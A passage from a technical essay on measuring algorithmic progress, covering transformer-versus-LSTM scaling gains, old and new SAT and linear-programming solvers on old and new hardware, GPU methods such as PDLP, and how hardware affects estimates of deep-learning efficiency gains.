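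The compute-equivalent gain at any budget follows by setting the two losses equal. If an LSTM uses compute C and a transformer reaches the same loss with C′, then

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × C′^(−0.093)

and solving for C′ gives

gain = C / C′ = (39.7 / 86.2)^(1/0.093) × C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 0.00024 × C^0.28.

The gain is constant only if the two exponents are equal, because the power of C is then zero. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by 1.9:

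| LSTM's compute (FLOPs) | Loss | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 3.0 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

These gains are slightly lower than the published ones because the published exponents are rounded. The last two rows extrapolate far beyond the range of the experiments.

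Christiano's two matches can be adapted to compare the LSTM with the transformer. Suppose the old budget was 10¹⁶ FLOPs and the new one is 10²⁰. In the first match, the LSTM trains with the old budget, and the transformer matches it with a seventh of the compute. In the second, the transformer trains with the new budget, and the LSTM needs 5.4 × 10²² FLOPs to match it, or about 540 times as much. The second gain is about 76 times the first, which measures how much better the transformer suits bigger budgets.

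The gain shrinks as compute decreases. The two curves would meet at about 10¹³ FLOPs, and below that the LSTM would be better. A computer that sustained 100 million FLOPs per second, a plausible speed for a workstation of the late 1990s, would take 28 hours to reach that total. If the curves held that far down, a transformer would have had no advantage over an LSTM for someone with a day of computing on such a machine. The fits use only results from 10¹⁶ FLOPs upwards, so this is a rough guess about a range nobody measured.

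The gain from a newer method can shrink before it grows as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues also compared two rules for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The Kaplan rule, from 2020, puts most of any extra compute into a larger model, while the Chinchilla rule, from 2022, increases both about equally. They assumed that the Chinchilla rule is optimal and calculated how much compute the Kaplan rule wastes. Their formula gives a gain factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and about 7 at 10²³. A re-run at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would therefore show almost no progress between the 2020 and 2022 rules.

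### New methods that look worse in a small re-run

Researchers who cannot afford large training runs often compare methods on small models, which can hide or exaggerate progress. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added several newer techniques to two sizes of a small language model. They measured how many training steps each version needed to match the plain model's loss. A gain below 1 means the technique made training less efficient.

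| Technique | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| The last two with Flash Attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, and multi-query attention saves memory by sharing data between parts of the attention layer. Both hurt the smaller model and had little effect on the larger one. Their main purpose is to make processing long texts and generating text more efficient, which this test did not measure.

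Sanderson and colleagues class the other techniques as independent of compute because they helped at both model sizes. But the techniques' combined gain fell by almost half in the larger model, so a re-run on the small model alone would have overstated the gain at the larger size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Every run also stopped after 50,000 steps, although the full-size model needs about 600,000 to finish training.

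The estimate for the transformer itself comes from the translation results in its original 2017 paper. From English to German, the smaller transformer outperformed the best earlier system, an ensemble of convolutional networks, with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ training FLOPs instead of 7.7 × 10¹⁹, at least a 23-fold reduction in compute. From English to French, the larger transformer performed about as well as a similar ensemble with 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs instead of 1.2 × 10²¹, about a 50-fold reduction. These gains are of the same order of magnitude as the extrapolated 77 and come from training runs at 2017 scale, although the task and the competing methods were different.

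### Fast progress against one baseline, none against another

When the size of a gain depends on compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old method is the baseline. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, illustrates this with a thought experiment in which everybody switches from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then only trains bigger transformers until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold as budgets increase over that period, a comparison with the LSTM shows algorithms improving by 39% a year, even though nobody has improved an algorithm since 2018.

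Gundlach and colleagues made the same point with their fitted curves. They considered a series of ever larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The compute-equivalent gain of these models over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their gain over "dense" transformers, which activate the whole network, doesn't grow at all because it is always 2.

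The growth rate of zero is probably too low. Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from earlier publications and assumed it stays constant. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two later studies in which the advantage of a mixture of experts over a dense transformer grows with compute. One estimated a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and the other a factor of 20 at only 10²⁰. Either estimate would make the growth rate positive. The difference between the two baselines would remain, because the LSTM also falls further behind each year.

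Both rates are correct for their baselines. The 63% rate measures how quickly a laboratory that had kept using LSTMs would fall behind as budgets grew. It is a poor guide to how fast today's methods are improving, which is what forecasters usually want to know. If the budget were instead fixed at, say, 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the transformer would contribute a one-time gain of about 26 and no further growth.

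### How reliable is the LSTM's curve?

The growing gap depends on a small difference between two exponents, and poor tuning of the LSTM could produce such a difference. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) points out that adjusting hyperparameters wrongly as models grow makes the fitted curve worse, so it fits a separate recipe to each architecture. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the LSTM's learning rate at each size, but took most other settings from Melis and colleagues' recipe for a network of about 10 million parameters. They also tested a two-layer LSTM, which did worse than the one-layer version at every size.

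They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find better settings, perhaps even ones that change the exponent. They found very little published work on how to scale LSTMs, whereas researchers spent years working out how to scale transformers. The length of the training sequences is especially suspect, because training adjusted the LSTM using 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer learned from sequences of 128. *How Model Growth* attributes the transformer's better exponent in an earlier study to its use of long contexts, so the shorter stretches may have held the LSTM back.

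Other studies disagree about whether the exponents differ. Gundlach and colleagues cite a speech study in which transformers also had a steeper curve than LSTMs, and a translation study that found little difference between transformers and hybrids of transformers and LSTMs. They left out all LSTM versions from after 2018. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned LSTM scales competitively with transformers. The widening gap therefore applies to the older LSTM, but not necessarily to all recurrent networks.

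Extrapolation adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI accepts that many gains probably depend on scale, but objects that Gundlach and colleagues extended results from LSTMs trained with under 10¹⁷ FLOPs to budgets of 10²³. Even the gain of 29 appears to involve some extrapolation, because the fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs. The largest LSTM run took about 10¹⁷, assuming six operations per parameter per token.

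Small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such distances. Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed. Their estimate of the total gain from LSTMs to the models of 2023, which includes later improvements, fell from 3,360 to as little as 485 or rose to as much as 35,860. The gain still grows in every case, but its size at today's budgets is uncertain by a factor of about ten each way.

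### More arithmetic is not the same as slower arithmetic

Gundlach and colleagues count FLOPs, so the LSTM's poor utilisation of GPUs plays no part in their results. On a single machine, the gain in hours combines the LSTM's extra arithmetic with its lower utilisation:

gain in hours = compute-equivalent gain × (transformer's utilisation / LSTM's utilisation)

If the transformer's utilisation were three times the LSTM's, the gains of 7.9 and 29 would become 24 and 87. Larger networks and batches keep a GPU busier, so the LSTM's utilisation may improve with scale even as its disadvantage in FLOPs grows. Better GPU code could remove the factor of three, but the gain would still be 3.7 times as large at the harder threshold as at the easier one.

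## Solvers run on both old and new machines

Solvers are programs that accept any problem written in a standard form and search for a solution. They have been researchers' best chance to complete all four runs of a crossed experiment, with old and new solvers each run on old and new machines. SAT solvers have shared one input format since 1993, so a solver from 1996 can still read most current problems. Solvers for linear and mixed-integer programs are commercial products with dated releases, and some of the old releases still run.

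### The SAT time leap

A SAT problem is a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", in which each variable is either true or false. A solver must either find values that make every clause true or prove that none exist. The leading solvers of the early 1990s guessed a value, worked out what followed from it, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Later in the decade, solvers began to add a new clause after each contradiction, which keeps the search from repeating the mistake elsewhere.

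Fichte and colleagues picked three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They ran all six on a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 and on a Xeon server from 2019. On each of 200 problems, a solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. The table shows how many problems each one solved:

| | Pentium III (1999) | Xeon (2019) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 1.04 |
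| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 1.48 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 2.51 |
| **Old solvers, summed** | 158 | 240 | 1.52 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 1.77 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 | 1.94 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 2.53 |
| **New solvers, summed** | 281 | 573 | 2.04 |
| **Gain from the new solvers** | 1.8× | 2.4× | |

A re-run on the Xeon alone would have overstated the gain on the Pentium by about a third. The experimenters were more interested in comparing new solvers on the old machine (281) with old solvers on the new machine (240). They concluded that two decades of better algorithms had mattered at least as much as two decades of better hardware. The new solvers' lead disappears if one counts only the best of the three solvers on each problem, because both teams then solve 124.

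The ratios in the table compare problems solved, not computing time. Each solver could solve at most 200 problems, so the new solvers, which solved 573 of a possible 600 on the Xeon, had little room to do better. Counting failures instead gives very different ratios. On the Pentium, the old solvers failed 442 times and the new ones 319 times, a ratio of 1.4. On the Xeon, they failed 360 and 27 times, a ratio of 13. The interaction is therefore about 1.3 for solved problems and nearly 10 for unsolved ones, and neither figure measures how much computing time the new solvers save.

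If the Xeon is about 20 times as fast as the Pentium, roughly the ratio Koch and colleagues measured for a similar pair of machines, the 900-second time limit allows as much searching on the Pentium as 45 seconds would on the Xeon. The two columns then differ in search budget as well as processor design, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Which solvers gained from the new machine

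Solvers differed widely in how much they gained from the Xeon, which the sums don't show. Grasp solved only three more problems on the Xeon than on the Pentium, while siege solved two and a half times as many. The three new solvers ranked in opposite order on the two machines, with Glucose first on the Pentium and MapleSat19 first on the Xeon.

The choice of solvers can therefore determine the direction of the bias. A modern re-run exaggerates the gain from Grasp to MapleSat19, which is 1.05 on the Pentium and 2.6 on the Xeon, but understates the gain from siege to Glucose, which is 2.9 on the Pentium and 2.0 on the Xeon.

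MapleSat19 had won the 2019 SAT Race, yet on the Pentium it solved 29 fewer problems than Glucose. It also solved fewer than the 84 solved by MiniSat, a 2008 solver that the experimenters ran as an extra. On the Xeon, MapleSat19 solved 195 problems and MiniSat solved 178. Comparing these two programs would therefore show an improvement from 2008 to 2019 on the Xeon but a decline on the Pentium.

Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this. They suspected the solver's data structures, its rules for learning and restarting, and strong tuning for modern hardware. Their suspicion fits the results for another solver, Lingeling, whose 2019 version also did badly on the Pentium, solving 70 problems against 87 for the 2013 version. It fits CaDiCal less well, since that solver is just as recent and uses some of the same techniques but did much better. Testing the idea would require retuning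 MapleSat19 for the Pentium, which nobody has done.

The benefit of preprocessing, which simplifies a formula before the search begins, also differed between the machines. Donald Knuth has written solvers in the styles of several periods, including one that backtracks without learning clauses. On the Pentium, that solver solved 6 problems without his preprocessor and 4 with it. On the Xeon, it solved 4 without the preprocessor and 45 with it. The solver without preprocessing should not have done worse on the faster machine, so differences of two or three problems mean little, but a gain of 41 is hard to dismiss.

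### What the experiment had to change

None of the four cells fully reproduces historical conditions. Even the Pentium ran Debian 10, a version of Linux from 2019, with a compiler almost as recent. The experimenters used recent software because old Linux distributions were hard to find and would not have run on the Xeon, and because they thought new solvers should benefit from newer systems and compilers. But the old solvers benefited too, so the results in the old/old cell may be better than any user got in 1999.

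The old programs were also difficult to find and run. The source code of siege seems to be lost, so the experimenters used a surviving compiled copy. They had only a compiled copy of BerkMin, another well-known solver of the period, and could not get it to run. Other programs needed changes to compile with a modern compiler. Some crashed or solved fewer problems when compiled for 64-bit processors, so the experimenters compiled them for 32 bits.

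The old computer also limited the choice of problems. A test set from the early 1990s was too easy, since Glucose solved almost every problem in under a second, while some recent competition problems were too large for the Pentium. The experiment therefore used problems from competitions around 2009 to 2012, with the same 512-megabyte limit on both machines. This leaves out very large problems, where adaptation to modern hardware might matter most, so the interaction may be larger in ordinary use.

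A more serious objection is that Fichte and colleagues did not check whether the solvers' answers were correct. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) call the experiment "bogus" for this reason in *The SAT Museum*. They point to a problem that zChaff wrongly declared satisfiable within a tenth of a second and that Grasp also got wrong. They found nine contradictory answers for the old solvers on the new machine, not counting problems that only zChaff reported solving.

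Removing nine answers from the old solvers' 240 would raise the gain on the Xeon only from 2.39 to 2.48. The full correction could be larger, and Biere and colleagues say it makes the new solvers look much better than reported. The Pentium results for the old solvers may contain similar errors, so the corrected interaction is unknown. The reversal between Glucose and MapleSat19 is more reliable evidence, because the solvers that Biere and colleagues name as having errors are all old.

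### Thirty years of winners on one machine

Biere and colleagues collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, and repaired them to run on a Xeon from 2016. Each solver had 5,000 seconds and up to 127 gigabytes of memory per problem. The 2,000 problems came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022.

Recent solvers did better on all six sets, with small exceptions. This is good evidence against the view, held by some experts, that SAT solving had seen no major advance in almost two decades. The newer solvers also did better on the problems from 2002 and 2011, so their lead can't be explained only by recent competitions choosing problems that suit them. Much of the progress came in jumps, including one when preprocessing was introduced around 2005.

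The museum covers only the new-machine column of the four-run table, though in great detail. Its results show how much better a 2022 solver is on a 2016 computer, but not how much better it would have been for a user in 1997, or whether the ranking would have been the same. The ranking might have differed, because MapleSat19 beats MiniSat on all six of the museum's sets but lost to it on the Pentium in the time leap.

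The museum also contains the 2016 winner, which has a setting that depends directly on the speed of the machine. After 2,500 seconds, it switches to another rule for choosing which variable to try next. On a computer 20 times slower, it would have done only a twentieth as much searching by then. With the time leap's 900-second limit, it would never switch.

Biere and colleagues had to decide how far to repair the old programs. They removed a limit that prevented Boehm1, the 1992 winner, from reading problems with more than 1,000 variables. They considered giving it more memory for its nested calls, which would have prevented some crashes, but kept the system's default. In other solvers, they fixed errors that had led to wrong answers. They acknowledge an interest in the result, since they all enter or help to run the SAT competitions.

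Results outside the competitions are less uniform. Biere and colleagues cite a study that ran the 2016 to 2020 competition winners on problems where a solver must satisfy as many clauses as possible. It found improvements over MiniSat on only two families of problems.

### Successive releases of one solver

In linear and mixed-integer programming, Robert Bixby, who co-founded the solver company Gurobi, made one kind of comparison famous. He ran successive releases of the same commercial solver on one computer. The speedup from one release to the next then excludes any change in the hardware. Koch and colleagues summarise his studies and later ones by other researchers, all using the solver CPLEX:

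| Releases compared | Problems | Average speedup | Speedup on hard or large problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2001 | 677 linear | 2.3× | over 20× |
| 1997 to 2002 | 758 mixed-integer | 12× | 528× |
| 2002 to 2012 | 2,928 mixed-integer | 4.7× | up to 79× |
| 1991 to 2007 | 1,734 mixed-integer | 68× | |

The choice of problems and the use of a time limit can both bias the figures in the last column. For the factor of 528, the hard problems were those that took the older release more than 27 hours. Choosing problems that the old program solves slowly tends to make it look bad. A time limit has the opposite effect. Hernandez and Brown point out that weak early solvers hit the limit more often, which hides how long they would have taken. They also note that the head of Gurobi designed and analysed the benchmark they discuss, and had an incentive to show a lot of progress.

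*The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart in which Bixby extends such comparisons from 1990 to 2019, and describes the speedup as independent of hardware. The speedup is independent of the new machine's higher speed, but not of the interaction between solver and hardware. Multiplying gains from separate comparisons can add another error. Multiplying 12 by 4.7 gives a 57-fold gain from 1997 to 2012, but this holds only if the gain from 1997 to 2002 would be the same on the computer used for the later comparison.

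### The 43,000-fold gain

Discussions of algorithmic progress often cite a much larger number, a 43,000-fold gain in linear programming. It comes from *Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which credits the mathematician Martin Grötschel. His example was a single production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about a minute, 43 million times as fast. The report attributes a factor of about 1,000 to faster processors and about 43,000 to better algorithms.

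The 82 years must be a calculated time, since nobody could have run the program for that long. If the factor of 1,000 for processors is right for this program, the 1988 method would have needed 30 days on the 2003 computer, and cutting that to one minute is a 43,000-fold gain. Read this way, the figure measures the gain on the new machine. It doesn't show how fast the 2003 method would have been on a 1988 computer, which may not have had enough memory for the model.

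The factor of 43,000 also comes from a single model, and speedups vary enormously between models, so it is a poor estimate of typical progress in linear programming. Bixby's average for a similar period was a factor of about 1,000. Koch and colleagues list nine mixed-integer problems for which better hardware and software together gave speedups from 33 to 43,725. The last number's similarity to Grötschel's is a coincidence.

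### Two decades of mathematical programming

Koch and colleagues compared the best solvers available at the start and end of the period from about 2001 to 2020, instead of releases of one product. For each problem, they took the fastest result from three old solvers and the fastest from up to five new ones. The old solvers were versions of CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK from 2000 to 2003. The new set added Gurobi and COPT, and each new solver ran with one thread and with eight on an eight-core Intel i7 with 64 gigabytes of memory.

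This produced the factors of 9 for linear programs and 50 for mixed-integer programs. Both factors cover only problems that old and new solvers could finish within a day, which were 56 of 60 linear programs but only 105 of 339 mixed-integer ones. A standard set of 240 mixed-integer problems included 149 that no old solver could finish in a day on the modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on these.

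Including such problems can produce almost any speedup, because it depends on how long a failed run counts for. Koch and colleagues demonstrate this on the set of 240:

| How an unsolved problem counts | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| As the time limit | 37× | 335× |
| As 10 times the limit | 226× | 1,647× |
| As 100 times the limit | 1,374× | 8,125× |

They preferred to report the factor of 50 together with the number of newly solvable problems. They believe the factor considerably understates the progress in algorithms, since it leaves out the problems that improved most. But they also dropped problems that the old solvers found easy, and developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the same test problems, both of which push the factor upwards.

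Koch and colleagues' hardware factor of 20 came partly from network-flow code that had barely changed in twenty years. On each problem, the 2000 and 2019 releases of CPLEX took the same number of steps, and they averaged 55.6 and 55.8 seconds on an otherwise idle i7. The old release averaged 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III, according to their slides. Even with the same program, the speedup from the new machine ranged from 16 on one problem to 39 on another. When the i7's other cores were busy, the average speedup fell to about 9.5.

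The study did not run the new solvers on old hardware, although Erdil and Besiroglu describe it as if it had. It therefore does not measure the interaction between algorithms and hardware. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) reports speedups of three to six orders of magnitude for mixed-integer solvers since the early 2000s. That range combines gains from algorithms and hardware, so it should not be used as an estimate of the algorithmic factor alone.

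Modern hardware could speed up the new solvers more than the old ones, or less. Extra cores favour the new solvers. But mixed-integer solvers split a problem into many smaller ones, and much of the progress since 2001 has gone into needing fewer of them. The old solvers finished 2 of the 339 problems without any splitting, and the new ones finished 25. Extra cores help mainly by working on many of the smaller problems at once, so they help less when a solver avoids splitting. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms no longer reinforce each other as well as they once did.

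### How GPUs changed the ranking

In 2020, as far as Koch and colleagues knew, none of the leading solvers used GPUs. The matrices in linear programs are usually mostly zeros, and the standard methods handle them with irregular operations that run poorly on GPUs. Within a few years, leading solvers had begun to use GPUs with a different kind of method.

The simplex method, from the 1940s, moves from one corner of the set of allowed solutions to the next. Each move depends on the previous one, and solving a problem can take millions of moves. Touretzky, Luce and Torres Sanchez, who work on Gurobi, say the simplex method is hard to run in parallel on an ordinary processor and even harder on a GPU. Interior-point methods, also known as barrier methods, date from the 1980s and take far fewer steps, but they must factorise a large matrix at each step.

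First-order methods avoid factorisation. Suppose the task is to make c · x as small as possible while Ax = b and no entry of x is negative. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG) keeps a trial solution x and a list of prices y, with one price for each constraint. It repeats two updates:

x_new = max(0, x − η(c − Aᵀy))

y_new = y + σ(b − A(2x_new − x))

The first update moves x towards a lower cost at the current prices. The second changes the price of each constraint that the solution violates. The step sizes are η and σ. Almost all the work is multiplying A and its transpose by vectors, and a GPU can compute many entries of each product at once. However, the method may need a huge number of updates to reach an accurate answer, which long kept first-order methods from practical use in linear programming.

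PDLP, a solver published by Google researchers in 2021, added restarts and other improvements to PDHG. *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) then adapted it to GPUs and compared both versions with Gurobi on a public set of 49 linear programs. The average times below are for runs without presolve, a preliminary step that simplifies the problem:

| Method | Looser tolerance (10⁻⁴) | Tighter tolerance (10⁻⁸) |
|---|---|---|
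| PDLP, ordinary processor, 4 threads | 303 s | 930 s |
| Gurobi simplex (dual version) | 1,201 s | 1,117 s |
| Gurobi barrier | 108 s | 128 s |
| cuPDLP.jl, GPU | 71 s | 232 s |

At the looser tolerance, PDLP took 2.8 times as long as the barrier method on an ordinary processor, but its GPU version took a third less time than the barrier method. The barrier method was faster than both versions at the tighter tolerance, and at both tolerances once presolve was on. The ranking therefore depends on the machine, the required accuracy and whether presolve is on. These times are averages that count each unsolved problem as taking the full time limit, so they understate how long the weaker methods would take.

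Some of the later progress came from fitting the method to the GPU more closely. *cuPDLPx* (Lu, Peng and Yang, 2025) made the method about 2.5 to 6.8 times faster on standard test sets. One change replaced the search for a good step size with a fixed step, partly because the search runs in sequence, which does not suit a GPU. Rewriting the program in C contributed only about 20%. All the timings are from an H100 GPU, so they don't show how much the new version would gain on an ordinary processor.

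*Empirical Asymptotic Runtime Analysis of Linear Programming Algorithms* (Rothberg, 2026) gives figures for estimating the interaction. Rothberg ran Gurobi's interior-point and PDHG methods on an 8-core computer and on a larger system with a 64-core processor and a recent GPU. On large problems, the larger system ran each interior-point step about 8 times as fast on its processor and each PDHG step about 40 times as fast on its GPU. If the number of steps stays the same and other stages take little time, PDHG's speedup from the larger system is 40 / 8 = 5 times that of the interior-point method.

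On the bigger system, Rothberg compared the methods on six kinds of synthetic problem modelled on practical tasks such as airline scheduling and power generation. PDHG was faster on two, the interior-point method was faster on one, and they roughly tied on three. With an interaction of 5, PDHG would have been clearly slower on those three on the smaller computer. The comparison also favours PDHG because its errors were typically 10,000 to 100,000 times as large as the interior-point method's. When Rothberg added a step that turns each result into an accurate corner solution, the interior-point method was faster on two kinds of problem and PDHG on one. They were similar on two others, and the added step never succeeded on the sixth.

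More results from 2026 show how much the ranking of solvers varies with the problem. *D-PDLP* (2026) reports that cuPDLPx on one GPU took about 2.1 times as long as the commercial solver COPT on medium-sized problems, and solved 46 of them while COPT solved 50. Lu and Tang (2026), in *H-PDLP*, tested whether solvers could recognise 334 problems that have no best solution, either because the constraints conflict or because the objective can improve without limit. Without presolve, the original PDLP recognised 243 on 16 processor cores and averaged 305 seconds. A new first-order method on an H100 recognised 326 and averaged about 6 seconds, about as fast as Gurobi's dual simplex, which recognised 332 on the 16 cores. The new method differs from PDLP in more than its hardware, so the comparison does not isolate the GPU's contribution.

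GPUs have the clearest advantage on very large problems. *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale* (2026) includes a production-and-inventory problem with 500 million nonzero entries. In earlier published tests on ordinary processors, Gurobi solved it in 5.8 hours, while PDLP failed to reach the target. A GPU solver based on PDLP took 39 minutes on a single H200, so the new hardware allowed a method that had failed to beat Gurobi's time. The processor results, however, come from a different group's experiment.

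A re-run on a modern GPU would therefore make the move from the simplex method to PDLP look like a large advance on many big problems, although the same change might have made performance worse on a computer from 2001. An old first-order program adapted to a GPU could also look much better today than it did to its designers.

### Counting operations and leaving the machine out

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, rather than running programs, to trace how the number of operations grows with problem size. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, about half of the algorithm families studied improved little or not at all. Those that did improve typically kept pace with Moore's law or beat it, at least on problems of moderate size.

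Suppose an old method needs n² operations and a new one needs n log₂ n. The new method needs about 100 times fewer operations for a problem of size 1,000, and about 50,000 times fewer for one of size 1,000,000. This ratio is the same for a computer from 1970 as for one from 2020, so processor design cannot bias it, but it does depend on the problem size chosen.

Like FLOP counts, these operation counts don't capture the speedup from reorganising a program to fit a cache. They also usually describe the worst case, which may be rare. The ellipsoid method is guaranteed to solve a linear program in time that grows only as a power of its size. The usual simplex methods lack this guarantee. Yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, no version of the ellipsoid method has performed well in practice, and researchers got far better results with the simplex method.

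Rothberg's measurements show how growth rates and hardware fit together. He modelled running time as a × Nᵇ, where N is the number of nonzero entries in the matrix. On production-planning problems, b was about 1.05 for PDHG and 1.68 for the interior-point method. PDHG therefore wins on sufficiently large problems, and the size at which it starts to win is

N* = (a_PDHG / a_interior)^(1/(1.68 − 1.05)).

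Suppose a new machine speeds up PDHG five times as much as it speeds up the rival solver, at every size. The ratio in brackets falls to a fifth, and N* becomes about 13 times smaller. The exponents stay the same, so an asymptotic comparison would show no change, even though PDHG is now the better choice for many more problems.

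## What the bias implies for estimates of deep-learning progress

The best-known estimates of progress in deep learning also use operation counts instead of hours. Hernandez and Brown re-ran image classifiers and found that the FLOPs needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to published results for the same task and got nine months. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted a similar model to results in text prediction and got about eight months. These estimates don't rely on timing old networks against new ones, so an old network's poor utilisation of modern chips doesn't count against it. Hardware still affects what the figures mean, and in one case it affects the data.

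### Counting FLOPs to AlexNet's accuracy

For each network, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the arithmetic for one image, the number of training images, and the number of passes needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and took 90 passes. EfficientNet-b0 needs 0.39 billion and took 4 passes. The training images are the same, so the gain is

(0.77 / 0.39) × (90 / 4) ≈ 2.0 × 22 = 44.

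The networks that held the record in turn combined the two kinds of saving differently:

| Network | Fewer passes | Fewer FLOPs per pass | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11× | 0.38× | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 8.2× | 1.35× | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 3.8× | 5.5× | 21× |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 4.5× | 5.5× | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 22× | 2.0× | 44× |

This calculation doesn't account for the processor, but the two savings affect measured time differently. Needing fewer passes reduces the time by the same proportion on any machine. Halving the arithmetic in each pass halves the time only if the new network uses the processor as efficiently as the old one did. Hernandez and Brown counted FLOPs because arithmetic, more than memory or communication, usually limited the speed of their own research.

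The gain also depends on choices in the re-run that have nothing to do with hardware. With the usual settings, the learning rate drops tenfold after 30 passes through the training data, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy on the 31st. Lowering the rate smoothly instead often raised a network's measured efficiency two- to fourfold, with little effect on its final accuracy. AlexNet kept its stepped schedule from 2012, and the figures for EfficientNet came from its designers, so the choice of schedule mostly affects the networks in the middle of the trend.

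### Fitting a trend to published results

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results for more than a hundred ImageNet models. In their statistical model, accuracy depends on effective compute and effective data. The logarithm of effective compute is

constant + 0.159 × (years since 2012) + 0.154 × log(compute).

A year of better algorithms therefore helps as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. Averaging over many resampled versions of the data gives nine months, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 months.

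The fit can separate the effects of algorithms and compute only because papers from the same year used different amounts of compute. According to a reply in the forum discussion *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, models with unusual compute budgets for their year would help most, but training them now also has problems. Methods for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, and few researchers try to make new methods work well on small budgets.

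Hardware affects the estimates through the compute figures. For most models, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated FLOPs from the architecture and the number of passes, which don't depend on the processor. When they had to use training time instead, they multiplied it by the number of processors, the peak rate and the utilisation, which they often assumed to be 30%.

Suppose an early network and a later one did the same arithmetic, the early one at a true utilisation of 10% and the later one at 45%. Assuming 30% for both triples the estimate of the early network's FLOPs and cuts the later network's by a third. The later network then appears to need 4.5 times less compute, although only utilisation improved.

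Erdil and Besiroglu think their approach captures improvements in GPU libraries such as cuDNN, which Hernandez and Brown's approach might miss. That can be true only for models whose compute they worked out from training time, because a faster library doesn't change the data for the other models. They also left out networks found by automated architecture search, including EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold gain.

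Ho and colleagues used no training times in their main fit. They took 231 language models and related each one's loss to its number of parameters N, its number of training tokens D, and its year Y:

loss = A / (N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)))^α + B / (D × e^(b(Y − Y₀)))^β

The yearly rates at which better algorithms reduce the parameters (N) and tokens (D) needed for a given performance are a and b, respectively. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the compute needed falls at the sum of the two rates. The estimates are a ≈ 0.06 and b ≈ 0.9, which imply that the compute needed halves every eight to nine months. Nearly all of the estimated progress is therefore in the use of data, though each rate is very uncertain on its own. The method also can't distinguish more efficient use of data from improvements in data quality.

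Ho and colleagues list Flash Attention among the drivers of progress, yet it doesn't change the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the loss. If it halves the training time and a laboratory uses the saving to train on twice as many tokens, the fit attributes the improvement to more compute rather than a better algorithm. Ho and colleagues make a similar point about the transformer, which they estimate reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 7 (95% interval 3 to 46). They add that this may understate its value if it also made large amounts of compute easier to use.

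The widely quoted 22,000-fold gain comes from extending the trend over 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues point out that no comparison in their data shows a gain even half that large. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets, the product of roughly 352 for the move from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 for the Chinchilla rule and 2.6 for everything else. Gundlach and colleagues treat both totals as covering 2012 to 2023 and report a 6.5-fold gap. But if the compute required halved every eight months for eleven years, the gain would be about 93,000-fold, so the gap over equal periods is closer to 28-fold.

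*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. Its estimates of efficiency gains are higher than those from earlier work based on text prediction, but broadly consistent with them.

### Whitfill's correction

Fitting published results has a weakness that re-running networks avoids. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that laboratories choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work. If the laboratories with the best methods in a given year also train on the most data, their models do better for both reasons, but the fit attributes the whole improvement to data. This overstates the value of data, so a year of better algorithms looks equivalent to less extra data than it should, and the estimate of progress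 is too low.

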